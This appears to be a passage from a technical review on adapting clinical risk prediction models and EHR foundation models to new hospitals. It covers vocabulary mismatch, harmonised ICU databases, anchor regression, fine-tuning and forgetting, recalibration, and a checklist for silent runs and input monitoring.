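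Drugs with similar names may be given to very different patients. Hur, Lee and colleagues plotted their encoder's vectors for every description containing "hydrocortisone", a steroid. The vector for the 1% cream, which treats rashes, lay close to the one for the intravenous form, which doctors give in emergencies such as septic shock. They presented this closeness as a strength because it groups variants of one drug, but for predicting death, the route matters more than the ingredient. The model can learn to use the small difference between the vectors if the source data contain enough of both forms, but it may still mistake one form for the other when the target hospital uses a new name.

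Numbers are the clearest failure, because encoders treat digits as if they were words. In DescEmb's tests, the software could split 1351 into "13" and "51". DescEmb reduced this problem by splitting every number into single digits and marking each digit's place, so the first 1 in 1351 is marked as thousands and the last as units.

Guo, Vettese and colleagues tested a version of PORTER that wrote values, units and reference ranges into the descriptions instead of using the full model's numeric pathway. On MIMIC-IV its mean AUROC was 0.801, compared with 0.804 for a version with no numbers and 0.823 for the full model. They also checked whether an event's vector moves steadily away from its starting point as the value rises from low to high. The median rank correlation was 1.00 with the numeric pathway and 0.67 with numbers as text.

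The numeric pathway also has weak points. If a record lacks a reference range, the logarithm formula gives 0.25 for a glucose of 4.9 mmol/L and 0.64 for the same glucose in mg/dL, so the scaled value again depends on the unit. If two hospitals have different reference ranges for the same test, the same result gets different scaled values. The upper limit of 3 also hides differences among the sickest patients. With a normal range of 0.5 to 2.0 mmol/L, lactate results of 6 and 10 mmol/L both become 3.

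### The same description under different practices

Even an accurate encoder can lead to prediction errors when hospitals order the same test for different reasons. In the earlier lactate example, an order indicates a much higher risk at Hospital A, which tests mainly on suspicion, than at Hospital B, which tests everyone with a fever. The description is the same at both, so $B(d)$ is the same vector, and a model trained at A would overestimate the risk at B just as it would with a shared code.

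Like mapping, text descriptions can make a record that had probability zero at the source resemble the training data. They cannot correct a difference in $P(y \mid x)$ or represent an event that nobody recorded, such as the many cases of low platelets at SickKids that have no diagnosis code.

The transfer studies fit this explanation. In the MedRep study, every model that predicted long stays had an AUROC below 0.6 at the Seoul hospital, with or without the text vectors, and Kim and colleagues left those results out of their averages. Zhang's networks did worst on intensive care and readmission, which depend on bed numbers and local admission rules as well as illness. Neither study isolates the cause, and differences in patients could also have contributed.

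Text-based models also make mismatches harder to detect. When a fixed-vocabulary model drops 69% of events, the hospital can count them, but PORTER's out-of-vocabulary rate is always zero, even when its encoder represents a description incorrectly. To find these errors, a hospital could list its most frequent descriptions beside the nearest descriptions in the source hospital's records and ask a clinician to look for wrong pairs.

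## What harmonisation leaves, and what local data add

Mapping and text descriptions are both meant to give a model the same inputs at every hospital. Researchers can estimate the most accuracy these methods could recover by training and testing models on records that experts have already harmonised, so that every hospital supplies the same variables in the same units. If a model trained on these records still loses accuracy at a new hospital, a better vocabulary cannot restore it, but data from that hospital sometimes can.

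### Intensive care data from three continents

Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, harmonised eight intensive care databases and one emergency database from the United States, Europe and China, with more than 600,000 stays. They defined 141 variables (6 patient characteristics, 80 measurements and 55 treatments) and linked each to the matching entries in every database. Heparin, which prevents blood clots, had 148 entries, 75 of them in eICU.

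Throughout each stay, the models predicted death within 24 hours, circulatory failure within 8 hours, respiratory failure within 24 hours and kidney failure within 48 hours. For each database, the researchers trained one model on its own patients and another on all the other databases. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, did best overall. The table gives their AUROC for two outcomes and their average loss over all the outcomes tested.

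| Database | Country | Death: trained locally | Death: trained elsewhere | Circulatory failure: trained locally | Circulatory failure: trained elsewhere | Average loss, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | United States | 0.973 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.945 | 0.019 |
| eICU | United States | 0.958 | 0.922 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.028 |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 0.945 | 0.928 | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.014 |
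| AmsterdamUMCdb | Netherlands | 0.959 | 0.913 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.024 |
| SICdb | Austria | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.916 | 0.888 | 0.026 |
| PICdb | China (children) | 0.903 | 0.796 | 0.968 | 0.875 | 0.077 |
| Zigong | China | 0.922 | 0.724 | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.122 |

The average loss across the five American and European databases is 0.022, whereas losses in the Boston study reached 0.29 when models used raw item numbers. The two studies predicted different outcomes with different models, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that very large losses between adult intensive care units are mostly avoidable.

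The losses at the two Chinese databases are much larger. PICdb's patients are under one year old on average, while the other databases mostly cover adults. Zigong has only about 2,500 stays, all of patients with suspected infections. Its death figures are doubtful because the benchmark lists a death rate of 5.8% but a positive label for death in 43% of cases, so the label may have a different meaning there.

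Training on a single similar database often worked as well as training on all the others together. For predicting death in MIMIC-IV, a model trained on eICU alone had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.956 for one trained on all the other databases. However, Burger and colleagues picked the best single database after seeing the results, which a new hospital could not do.

### Differences that remain after harmonisation

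Some treatments are available only in certain places. Every hospital has a column in the harmonised data for levosimendan, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. The column has entries in the Swiss, Austrian and Zigong databases but in none of the American ones. A model that relies on this column after training in Switzerland would process every American patient as not having received the drug, just as it would if the drug's code were unknown.

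Hospitals also measure the same variable at different rates. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (King, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 harmonised measurements in MIMIC-III and in four regions of eICU. The table shows its figures converted to average recordings per patient per day.

| Measurement | MIMIC-III | Midwest | South | West | Northeast |
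|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 27.7 | 30.7 | 26.6 | 38.2 | 25.7 |
| Eye response (coma scale) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 12.1 |
| Blood pH | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Capillary refill | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

Staff in Boston recorded blood pH about four times as often as staff in any eICU region. The Midwest data contain no recordings of capillary refill, the time colour takes to return to a pressed fingertip.

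Outcome labels can also differ between hospitals, and mapping the inputs does not correct this. King and colleagues used diagnosis codes to label 25 conditions. Diabetes without complications is labelled in 19.3% of MIMIC-III stays in Boston but in only 0.2% to 1.1% of stays in the eICU regions. For coronary artery disease, the figures are 32.3% and 1.4% to 4.4%. Rates of death in hospital are much closer, at 13.2% in Boston and 8.5% to 14.4% in the eICU regions. Diabetes is probably not 20 times as common among the Boston patients, so most of the gap likely comes from how each hospital records diagnoses.

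Even a definition based on physiology may need local changes. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, define circulatory failure as a lactate above 2 mmol/L together with low blood pressure or treatment to raise it. A patient counts as free of it only if measurements confirm this. PICdb and Zigong have so few blood pressure readings that almost no patient there would have met that condition, so the researchers treated missing readings as normal in those two databases. A patient whose low blood pressure was never recorded may therefore count as free of circulatory failure. The researchers did the same for urine output, which helps to define kidney injury, in three databases.

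### Anchor regression

If relationships between variables differ from one hospital to another, developers can try to make a model rely on those that are the same everywhere. For example, vasopressors raise blood pressure at every hospital. Patients on vasopressors also often die at every hospital, but their death rate depends on how readily doctors prescribe the drugs. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, penalises a model for depending on relationships that vary between hospitals, such as the one between vasopressors and death. Londschien and colleagues applied it to about 400,000 patients in nine harmonised databases.

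The method adds a term to ordinary linear regression. Let $e$ be one of the source databases, $n_e$ the number of samples in it and $\bar r_e$ the model's average error there, counting overestimates and underestimates with opposite signs. The coefficients $\beta$ minimise

$$\sum_{e}\left[\sum_{i \in e}(y_i - x_i\beta)^2 + (\gamma - 1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\right].$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the second term is zero and the method is ordinary regression. Larger values push the average error in every database towards zero, even if individual predictions become a little less accurate. If the model underestimates by 0.1 on average in a database with 1,000 samples, the extra penalty is 10 at $\gamma = 2$ and 30 at $\gamma = 4$. In theory, $\gamma$ should match the size of the shift at the new hospital, relative to the differences among the source databases.

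Anchor regression cannot handle vocabulary mismatch by itself. The product $x_i\beta$ requires the same columns at every hospital, so the data must be harmonised first.

Londschien and colleagues also built a version for boosted trees, called anchor boosting. They predicted circulatory failure, kidney injury, and future levels of lactate and creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. They trained the models on the databases other than the target, but never on PICdb, Zigong, or NWICU (from 12 hospitals around Chicago), because these three differ most from the rest.

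Anchor boosting cut the squared error of day-ahead creatinine predictions by about 1% at four of the nine databases and by about 3% at PICdb. It also raised the AUPRC for kidney injury by about 4% at PICdb. These gains require favourable values of $\gamma$, which a hospital would have to choose without seeing the gains. The usual way to choose $\gamma$, holding out each source database in turn, gave values between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider those values reasonable for ordinary adult units but too small for the most unusual hospitals, where anchor boosting can help most.

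A 1% gain can still be equivalent to training on many more local patients. The researchers estimated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. At eICU, SICdb and Zigong, the linear version of the method roughly doubled that number. At PICdb, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched even the improved models, so an outside model was of little use there, with or without the penalty.

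### How many local patients an outside model is worth

The same comparison can guide a hospital that has some labelled patients of its own. Londschien and colleagues combined outside and local data by fitting a new model to local patients while holding it close to the outside one:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{i \in \text{target}} (y_i - x_i\beta)^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \beta - \hat\beta_{\text{source}} \rVert^2.$$

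The larger $\alpha$ is, the closer the coefficients stay to those from the source and the less the local data affect them. For trees, the researchers kept the splits and updated only the leaf values.

They drew local samples of increasing size, starting from 25 patients, and found that the best model depended on the sample size. With very few patients, the outside model did best without refitting. With more, the refitted model did best. Beyond a certain number, a model trained only on local patients was at least as good, and the outside data added nothing.

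The boundaries depend on the hospital and the outcome. For five of the six databases most similar to one another, outside data were equivalent to between 1,500 and 15,000 local patients, and stopped helping once there were between 10,000 and 50,000 local patients. For lactate and creatinine at PICdb, outside data were equivalent to about 100 local patients.

Burger and colleagues had found a similar pattern in tests on the Swiss database. Neural networks first trained on the other databases did better than a model trained from scratch until the hospital had tens of thousands of admissions. Most single hospitals have fewer intensive care patients than that for any one outcome.

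The upper limit may be higher for larger models. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* introduces ICareFM, a network trained on a larger harmonised collection from the same line of work. According to Londschien and colleagues, its developers found that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data. CAIM (2026), a medical AI centre in Vienna, announced a talk on a test of ICareFM at Robert Bosch Krankenhaus, a German hospital. According to the announcement, the adapted model did better than local models trained on more than 60,000 stays, by an unstated margin.

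Text-based models can achieve these gains without harmonised variables. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* compared a text-based model with one that used harmonised variables, after training both further on a tenth of the target hospital's data. Neither was consistently better across the pairs of databases. When trained further on all of the data, both performed nearly as well as models trained locally.

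### A Stanford network in Toronto and Boston

The intensive care models used about a hundred variables that experts had chosen. EHR foundation models use tens of thousands of codes, so harmonisation is never complete. *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2023) is one of the first tests of a public EHR foundation model outside the hospital where it was trained.

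The network, CLMBR-T-base, has 141 million parameters and learned to predict the next code in the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. The researchers converted records from SickKids and MIMIC-IV to OMOP, which the network requires, and compared four ways of predicting eight outcomes: death in hospital, a long stay, readmission and five abnormal laboratory results. Each network's summaries of the patients served as inputs to a logistic regression trained on local outcomes.

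| Model | SickKids: mean AUROC | MIMIC-IV: mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on counts of local codes | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford network, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford network after continued pretraining on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| Network pretrained from scratch on local records | 0.900 | 0.850 |

In continued pretraining, the network is trained further to predict the next code on the target hospital's patients, which requires no outcome labels. The unchanged network's lead over the boosted trees is not statistically significant at either hospital and could be due to chance, but the lead after continued pretraining is significant at both.

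Continued pretraining also required less data than pretraining from scratch. With 10% of the SickKids patients (about 160,000) or 40% of the MIMIC patients (about 116,000), its results did not differ significantly from those of a network pretrained from scratch on all patients in the same dataset. Many hospitals that could not assemble data on a million patients could assemble data on 100,000.

The reduction in the number of labelled patients needed was even larger. With 128 labelled examples, half with the outcome and half without, the network with continued pretraining reached a mean AUROC of 0.850 at SickKids and 0.798 on MIMIC. The boosted trees needed all the labelled admissions, tens of thousands of them, to reach 0.855 and 0.807. Without continued pretraining, the Stanford network scored 0.820 and 0.758 with 128 examples. On MIMIC it stopped improving at about 0.768, and the boosted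 trees overtook it at 1,024 examples.

The task is harder than the figure of 128 suggests. Only 0.6% of SickKids patients in the study died in hospital, so finding 64 patients who died takes about 11,000 admissions. The researchers also tuned every classifier on the full validation set, which a hospital with 128 labelled patients would not have.

The network ignored codes outside its vocabulary. It processed 50.9% fewer events at SickKids and 30.9% fewer on MIMIC than the networks pretrained locally. Continued pretraining did not change the vocabulary, so the network still ignored those events. The adapted network nonetheless came within 0.002 of the local ones. Either the ignored events added little information to the remaining ones, or pretraining on Stanford patients made up for the loss. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

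Performance also depended on the source hospital. On MIMIC, the unchanged Stanford network performed significantly better than a network from SickKids, which was trained only on children's records. Stanford's records come from both a general hospital and a children's hospital. The SickKids network averaged about 0.78 over the eight outcomes.

The vocabulary's limits are clearer in intensive care. *Clin-JEPA* reports that the Stanford vocabulary could represent 83.1% of laboratory events in an intensive care cohort, but only 12.6% of vital signs and 4.8% of drug events. On three benchmarks, the Stanford network's mean AUROC was 0.793, 0.753 and 0.838. A newer network scored 0.838, 0.817 and 0.868, although it was pretrained on one-fortieth as many patients and received only the first 24 hours of each stay. The two networks also differ in design, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due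 to the vocabulary.

### The same network in Portugal and Italy

A hospital in Portugal provides a harder test because its records are much sparser than Stanford's. *Predicting Hospital Admissions Using Pretrained EHR Embeddings* covers 200,000 adults there, who averaged 71 events each, compared with 707 per patient at Stanford. The hospital's records were in OMOP form, but its vocabulary overlapped only 58% with the network's. The researchers kept the network fixed and predicted four outcomes within 30 days.

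| Outcome within 30 days | AUROC: counts of local codes | AUROC: Stanford network |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned admission | 0.770 | 0.877 |
| Any admission | 0.767 | 0.814 |
| Emergency visit | 0.744 | 0.782 |
| Readmission | 0.922 | 0.923 |

The network helped most with unplanned admissions, which only 0.4% of patients had. Its AUPRC for them was 0.037, compared with 0.011 for the counts. Even so, a clinic that acted on these predictions would mostly contact patients who were not about to be admitted.

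The network helped more for patients with longer histories. In predicting any admission, its AUROC was 0.694 in the quarter of patients with the fewest codes and 0.870 in the quarter with the most, where its lead over the counts reached 0.105. A longer history gives the network more familiar codes, though it also describes the patient better whatever the vocabulary.

The network's predictions were less well calibrated than those of the simpler models, and the researchers concluded that a hospital would have to recalibrate them before use. Guo, Fries and colleagues found the opposite in Toronto and Boston. They sorted patients into ten groups by predicted risk and averaged the gap between the predicted and actual rates in each group. At SickKids, the average gap was 0.005 for the unchanged Stanford network and 0.015 for the boosted trees. For death in hospital, the trees' gap was 0.013, about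 twice the death rate. A network that is well calibrated at one hospital may therefore not be at another.

Hospitals can raise the overlap by changing their data instead of the network. In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, an Italian hospital's OMOP records had hundreds of thousands of distinct concepts, while the network's vocabulary had 26,249 tokens. For each missing concept, the study searched OMOP's links for an equivalent, then for a more general parent, until it found one that the network knew. This recovers events but loses detail, as grouping codes does.

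A mapping between vocabularies is not always available. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) omits a planned comparison with the Stanford network on a private data set because the researchers found no mapping between the network's vocabulary and the data set's.

### From Boston to Chicago

Burkhart and colleagues' transfer from MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset, to the University of Chicago's medical centre went badly when they used no Chicago outcomes. Both hospitals' records used the same intensive care format and broad categories but were still very different. In its first 24 hours, an average admission produced 97 tokens in the Boston test data and 405 in the Chicago data. A program trained to recognise typical Boston admissions classed 48% of Chicago admissions as unusual, compared with 9% of new Boston admissions.

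The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the network's weights to predict one outcome. They fine-tuned first on Boston patients and then on 5% of the Chicago patients, who had about 7,000 admissions. The table gives the AUROC in Chicago.

| Training | Death in hospital | Stay over 7 days | Later move to intensive care | Later ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network, classifier trained in Boston | 0.878 | 0.651 | 0.529 | 0.610 |
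| Network fine-tuned in Boston | 0.914 | 0.750 | 0.615 | 0.675 |
| Network fine-tuned in Boston, then in Chicago | 0.892 | 0.727 | 0.766 | 0.808 |

Fine-tuning in Boston raised the AUROC for predicting a long stay by 0.099 in Chicago but by only 0.006 in Boston. The Boston results alone would have given a hospital almost no reason to fine-tune.

The Chicago admissions helped most in predicting later transfer to intensive care, which depends on local rules, and raised the AUROC from 0.615 to 0.766. They slightly worsened predictions of death and long stays. Only about 150 of the Chicago patients died, and all of them arrived between 1 March and 5 April 2020, at the start of the pandemic. With so few deaths from such an unusual period, the network may have learned patterns that did not hold for the test patients, who arrived later.

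Burkhart and colleagues suspect that imperfect standardisation also reduced accuracy somewhat. For example, their categories merge potassium measured in whole blood with potassium measured in serum, and the two can differ when a sample is damaged.

### Accuracy lost at the first hospital

When a network trains further on a new hospital's patients, it can become worse at predicting outcomes for patients at the original hospital, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. King and colleagues measured it by training a network on MIMIC-III and then on one of the four eICU regions, using the same 17 variables throughout.

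They compared plain fine-tuning with two remedies. Replay mixes stored examples from Boston into the new training data, 500 of them for two of the tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in Boston:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new region, $\theta_i$ a weight, $\theta_i^{*}$ its value after training in Boston and $F_i$ an estimate of its importance there. The researchers' own method combines the two.

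King and colleagues average the scores in Boston and in the new region and do not report them separately. The ranges below cover the four regions. The last row uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Boston, before transfer | Average after plain fine-tuning | Average with the combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 0.836 | 0.846–0.853 | 0.860–0.877 |
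| 25 diagnoses (AUROC) | 0.763 | 0.661–0.677 | 0.722–0.744 |
| Death within 24 hours (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.768–0.864 | 0.793–0.850 |
| Remaining length of stay (kappa) | 0.331 | 0.036–0.095 | 0.177–0.227 |

The loss in Boston has to be inferred. For the 25 diagnoses, the AUROC averaged over Boston and the South was 0.662 after plain fine-tuning and 0.744 with the combined method. If plain fine-tuning, which used only Southern patients in its second stage, did at least as well in the South as the combined method, its AUROC in Boston was at least 0.16 lower than the combined method's, twice the difference between the averages. If the combined method also did no better in Boston than the original network, whose AUROC there was 0.763, plain fine-tuning's was at most about 0.60.

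Diagnosis prediction is also the task whose labels differ most between the hospitals. A network that learns that almost nobody in the South has a code for uncomplicated diabetes will then miss the condition in Boston. Networks show little sign of forgetting how to predict death in hospital, which means the same thing everywhere.

EWC alone left the average for diagnoses in the South unchanged at 0.662. Most of the improvement came from replay, but replay requires the first hospital to send patient records to the second, which privacy rules often prevent. A hospital that adapts a model only for its own patients can ignore forgetting, but it matters to a hospital group that runs one network at several sites, or to developers who keep updating a shared one.

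### Recalibration, a new classifier and continued pretraining

A hospital with some data of its own can repair different parts of the mismatch by recalibrating the model's predictions, training a new final classifier, or continuing pretraining with new codes added.

Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without changing the model. The usual form has two parameters:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

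where $p$ is the old risk and $p'$ the new one. The hospital fits $a$ and $b$ to its own outcomes. This repairs a difference in how common the outcome is, and any loss of codes that affects all patients alike. As long as $b$ is positive, the order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC cannot improve.

Recalibration takes little data. For a rare outcome, the uncertainty in $a$ is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of cases, so 100 cases are enough to estimate the average odds to within about 20%. If only the outcome's rate differs, the single multiplier described earlier is enough, and calculating it requires only that rate. Guo, Fries and colleagues used such a multiplier for classifiers they had trained on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome.

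Training a new final classifier also changes the ranking, because the classifier learns how the network's summaries relate to local outcomes. It can correct for a test that doctors order on suspicion at one hospital and routinely at the other, provided the summary reflects that the test was ordered. It can also give more weight to familiar events that partly replace a lost one. It cannot use an event that the software dropped before the network received it.

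Continued pretraining changes the summaries themselves. The network learns which codes go together at the new hospital, how often staff record them and in what order. To repair the vocabulary as well, developers have to add the missing codes:

1. List the target hospital's codes that the network lacks and that occur often enough to learn from.
2. Give each one a new row in the lookup table and a new place among the codes that the network can predict.
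3. Choose starting values, either at random or from a related code or the code's text description.
4. Resume pretraining on local patients, then train a new classifier.

None of the transfer studies above carried out step 2. In Toronto and Boston the gain would probably have been small, since the adapted Stanford network already matched local networks whose vocabularies included every common code. The gain could be much larger in intensive care, where the vocabulary lacks most drugs and vital signs. Rare codes would benefit least, because a row changes only when its code occurs in training. Text encoders avoid the extra rows, but the one that Guo, Vettese and colleagues tested closed only about a third of the gap to a locally pretrained network on MIMIC-IV.

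In the earlier example of 1,000 patients and a vasopressor code unknown to the model, the 300 patients on the drug have a 62% risk of death and the others 27%. Suppose also that 80% of those on the drug and 10% of the others have a low blood pressure reading, recorded under a code the model knows, and that the reading adds no information about risk once drug use is known.

| Use of local data | Predicted risks | AUROC among the 1,000 |
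|---|---|---|
| None | 27% for everyone | 0.50 |
| Recalibration | 37.5% for everyone | 0.50 |
| New classifier | 54% for the 310 with a low reading, 30% for the other 690 | 0.61 |
| Vasopressor code added | 62% for the 300 on the drug, 27% for the other 700 | 0.66 |

The average predicted risk is right in each of the last three rows, so a check of overall calibration would not tell them apart.

Local training cannot recover an event that nobody at the hospital records. Local labels can also carry the hospital's coding habits into the model. If SickKids trained a classifier to predict its own diagnosis codes for low platelets, the classifier would learn which 3 in 100 affected children receive the code and would give low risks to most of the others.

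## Using a model at a new hospital

A hospital that wants to predict kidney injury, for example, can install a model trained at another institution or use the training software to train its own model on local records. Either way, staff need to check the inputs before clinicians see any predictions and keep checking them afterwards, because a model that has lost an input still produces a risk estimate for every patient.

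### One model or one pipeline

Hospitals that share one model must each supply codes from the model's vocabulary, usually by mapping their local codes to it. They can instead share a pipeline (the programs that extract the data, build the inputs and train the model), which each hospital uses to train its own model with its own vocabulary. Laboratory codes then don't need mapping, because each model learns from local patients' data how the local codes relate to the outcome.

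*A scalable approach for developing clinical risk prediction applications in different hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a shared pipeline at four German hospitals. All four used the ORBIS record system, and most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, the company that sells it. The models predicted delirium (acute confusion), sepsis and acute kidney injury during a hospital stay.

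Each hospital exported its data into tables with fixed names and columns but kept its own codes for laboratory tests and vital signs. The inputs also included earlier diagnoses, drugs and clinical terms that software found in free-text notes. The pipeline converted each measurement to low, normal or high, then trained a small neural network on 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest. A model's vocabulary was the list of values in its hospital's training records, and the software discarded any value not on that list.

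The table gives the AUROC at the end of the admission day and at discharge.

| Hospital | Delirium: admission | Delirium: discharge | Sepsis: admission | Sepsis: discharge | Kidney injury: admission | Kidney injury: discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 0.846 | 0.967 | 0.871 | 0.965 | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| Bad Oeynhausen | 0.752 | 0.980 | 0.827 | 0.962 | 0.804 | 0.958 |
| Krefeld | 0.832 | 0.926 | 0.854 | 0.939 | 0.839 | 0.892 |
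| Nürtingen | 0.853 | 0.931 | 0.893 | 0.956 | 0.837 | 0.881 |

The admission figures matter more because a prediction at discharge comes too late to prevent a complication. By then the record may also contain evidence of one. The researchers removed the obvious evidence, such as procalcitonin tests from the sepsis models, but say that some may remain in the drug data.

The researchers also tested a delirium model at Bad Oeynhausen without retraining it. The model came from the site where they had developed the software. Its AUROC was 0.618 on the admission day and 0.938 at discharge, compared with 0.752 and 0.980 for the hospital's own model.

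### The pipeline in daily use

Three of the hospitals then connected their models to their live record systems. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, 2022) reports an average AUROC at discharge of 0.942 on live data from the first half of 2021, compared with 0.948 on past data. Averaging the three hospitals' admission-day figures in the table gives 0.831 on live data and 0.839 on past data. The losses may be small partly because the training data came from the same production systems that later supplied the live data.

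The software logged every prediction request along with its inputs, so the researchers could run one hospital's requests through another hospital's model without installing that model. On average, the AUROC at discharge fell from 0.942 to 0.863 when a model came from another hospital. The kidney injury model from Bad Oeynhausen had the largest drop, 0.205 in Stuttgart.

Vocabulary mismatch is a plausible cause of much of this loss. In the 2021 study, the researchers hid one group of inputs at a time and measured the fall in AUROC. Hiding laboratory results lowered the AUROC of the kidney injury models by 0.053 to 0.092, more than hiding any other group, and laboratory codes differed between the hospitals. The delirium models depended most on terms from the notes, which are in German at every hospital, and the AUROC of the delirium model from Bad Oeynhausen fell by only 0.032 in Stuttgart.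 However, the patients also differed. Bad Oeynhausen specialises in heart disease and diabetes, and its patients stay about twice as long as those at the other hospitals.

The German results show that moving a model without mapping its codes is risky even between hospitals with the same record system. They do not show that a shared pipeline beats a shared model in general, because nobody had mapped the laboratory codes or refitted the models to local patients. The losses between adult intensive care units in the United States and Europe were far smaller when researchers had harmonised the inputs.

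Whether a pipeline or an adapted shared model works better depends mainly on how much local data a hospital has. Outside data stopped helping intensive care units that had tens of thousands of patients of their own, so a large hospital may do best with a pipeline and a smaller one with a shared model.

A group of ten hospitals that predicts three outcomes would have to maintain and validate 30 models if each hospital trained its own with a shared pipeline, or three models and ten mappings if the hospitals shared models. Local training also builds local coding habits into the models. The German outcome labels, for example, came from diagnosis codes that staff assigned at discharge.

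Adding a new hospital's data to the training set usually restores a model's accuracy there, but Lasko and colleagues note that its accuracy at a third hospital can still be close to chance. The model therefore needs to be checked separately at each additional hospital.

### Eight steps

These steps apply to both strategies, although a locally trained model needs less mapping.

| Step | What it needs | What it can miss |
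|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the model's full input list | The developer's cooperation | How staff at the source hospital used each code |
| 2. Measure coverage in the research copy and the live data feed | Several weeks of live data | Codes that both hospitals use differently |
| 3. Have clinicians review the mappings of the most influential inputs | A ranking of the inputs and some specialist time | Many small errors in minor inputs |
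| 4. Run the model silently on local patients | A log of inputs and predictions | How alerts would change care |
| 5. Check ranking and calibration, overall and by patient group | Outcomes, with at least 100 cases | Poor results in small groups |
| 6. Recalibrate or retrain | Local outcomes | Events that the software drops |
| 7. Set alarms on unseen codes and missing inputs | Normal rates from the silent run | Inputs that nobody chose to monitor |
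| 8. Repeat the checks after software upgrades and code-set changes | Notice from the laboratory and the IT department | Changes that nobody announces |

### Checks before the first prediction

A useful input list gives each input's code, coding system, unit and time window, the rule for filling in a missing value, and the share of source patients who had the input. A fixed-vocabulary model already has most of this in a file. For a text-based model, the equivalent is a list of the source hospital's descriptions and their frequencies. If a developer refuses to supply the list, the hospital can still identify some of the codes the model uses by adding one code at a time to an artificial patient and checking whether the predicted risk changes. A code that never changes any prediction is probably unknown to the model.

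The hospital can then calculate coverage and the out-of-vocabulary rate, using the formulas given earlier. It should do this for both the research copy of its data and the live feed, because the research copy can be more complete. In a documented near miss, the Danish leukaemia model received far fewer disease-stage entries in the live system than in the research data.

A research copy can also look too complete because it usually shows the record as it stood after the patient went home. An input should count as available only if it reached the system before the model made its prediction. If a nurse draws blood at 06:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 08:00, a model that runs at 07:00 cannot use the result. Diagnosis codes for the current stay often arrive only after discharge. The German pipeline left them out, though mainly to keep them from revealing the outcome.

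Clinicians cannot review thousands of mappings, so they should start with the inputs that affect predictions most. The developer can find these by hiding inputs, as Sun and colleagues did. Which inputs matter most depends on the outcome being predicted. Hiding the terms from clinical notes lowered the AUROC for delirium by 0.042 to 0.139, but for sepsis by at most 0.023, less than hiding the laboratory results did. Hiding drugs never lowered the AUROC by more than 0.0013. Drugs may still be important, since only two of the hospitals had any drug data, and at most 18% of their training records contained any.

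For each of these inputs, the reviewers need the local name, the mapped concept, the unit and a few typical values from both hospitals. They can easily spot a glucose result in the wrong unit when one hospital's median is 18 times the other's, but to find differences in when doctors order the test, they have to ask the staff who order it.

### The silent run

A silent run, in which nobody acts on the predictions, has to continue until enough patients have had the outcome. With 100 cases among 2,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.80 extends about 0.05 on either side. In a group with 20 cases among 400 patients, it extends about 0.12, so a hospital could easily miss a real difference in AUROC between groups.

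The groups should include wards, ages and any separate hospital sites, because coding habits vary among them. Comparing patients who have many unseen codes with those who have few also helps. The German software checked its acceptance criteria separately for each department, and a hospital could switch on alerts only in departments that met them.

A model can have a low AUROC at a new hospital because the hospital defines the outcome differently, even when the inputs are correct. According to Lasko and colleagues, a sepsis model from Epic, a major vendor of record systems, did worse at another site at least partly because researchers there defined sepsis more carefully. The hospital should therefore compare its definition of the outcome with the developer's before changing the model.

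If a model ranks patients well and only its predicted risks are wrong, recalibration is enough. The German models all needed it in principle, because they were trained on equal numbers of patients with and without the condition. In Stuttgart, 9.5% of patients in the live test had kidney injury. Correcting for this rate multiplies the odds by 0.095/0.905, or about 0.10, so a score of 0.75, the threshold for a red alert, would correspond to a risk of about 24% if the model had no other errors.

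The researchers recalibrated the Bad Oeynhausen models on the first half of the live data and tested them on the second half. They used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed rate and never reverses the order of two patients. Data were scarce, and the resulting curves had spikes. A two-parameter adjustment needs fewer cases than isotonic regression.

Recalibrating the sepsis models from Stuttgart and Bad Oeynhausen on Bad Oeynhausen patients did not make the Stuttgart model as useful there as the local one. If a model ranks patients' risk poorly, the hospital should look for important missing inputs before training a new final classifier or a new model. A classifier trained on incomplete inputs may hide a mapping error that could be fixed quickly.

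A silent run cannot show how clinicians will judge the alerts. In Stuttgart, users left 134 comments when they closed kidney injury alerts. They called 46 alerts useful and 37 false, and in the other 51 cases they already knew about the risk. Of the 37 patients whose alerts they called false, 20 had gone home by the time of the analysis, and four of those 20 had a diagnosis code for kidney injury. Nobody has yet measured whether the alerts improved patients' health.

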